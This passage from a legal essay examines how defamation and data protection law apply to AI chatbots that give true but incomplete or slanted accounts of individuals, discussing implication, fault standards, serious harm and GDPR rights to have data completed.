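These cases mostly concern statements the model made up. A model that repeats a slanted source raises a different legal problem, because a defamation claim normally requires a false statement. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that a claimant must prove the output is false and caused harm, which is already difficult when nobody outside the company can see how the model produced it.

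If a chatbot tells users only that Pell's project finished late and that an auditor found two missing expense reports, she can't point to a false sentence. Some American courts allow claims for defamation by implication, when true statements together imply a false fact. Pell would have to identify the false fact that the answer implies. "She wasted public money" might qualify, but "she is not very good at her job" is an opinion. Edwin Marl, the acquitted caretaker, has a better argument, because an answer that mentions only his arrest may imply that he is guilty or still awaiting trial.

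Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon, and had his conviction expunged. Durkin let the claim about the supposed life sentence proceed, but not the claim about an overview that said Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". That statement was true, but a reader who saw only that would learn nothing about his later work for the FBI.

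Fault and harm are also hard to prove. American public figures must prove that a defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a public official such as Pell may face the same test. Marl probably would not, but few people are likely to ask a chatbot about him. Tedone notes that English law requires serious harm, which is hard to show when only a few users see an answer and its wording varies between them. The people with the least coverage may therefore have the most trouble proving harm, even if one of those few users is a prospective employer.

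Data protection law is better suited to omissions, at least in principle. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, which could help Marl. It also gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, taking into account why an organisation is using it. Pell could argue that an account of her pipe project is incomplete without the saving. But a developer with no index by person can't open her record and add a sentence. The noyb complaints also concern false statements, so a decision on them may not settle what a developer must do for someone whose portrait is true but incomplete.
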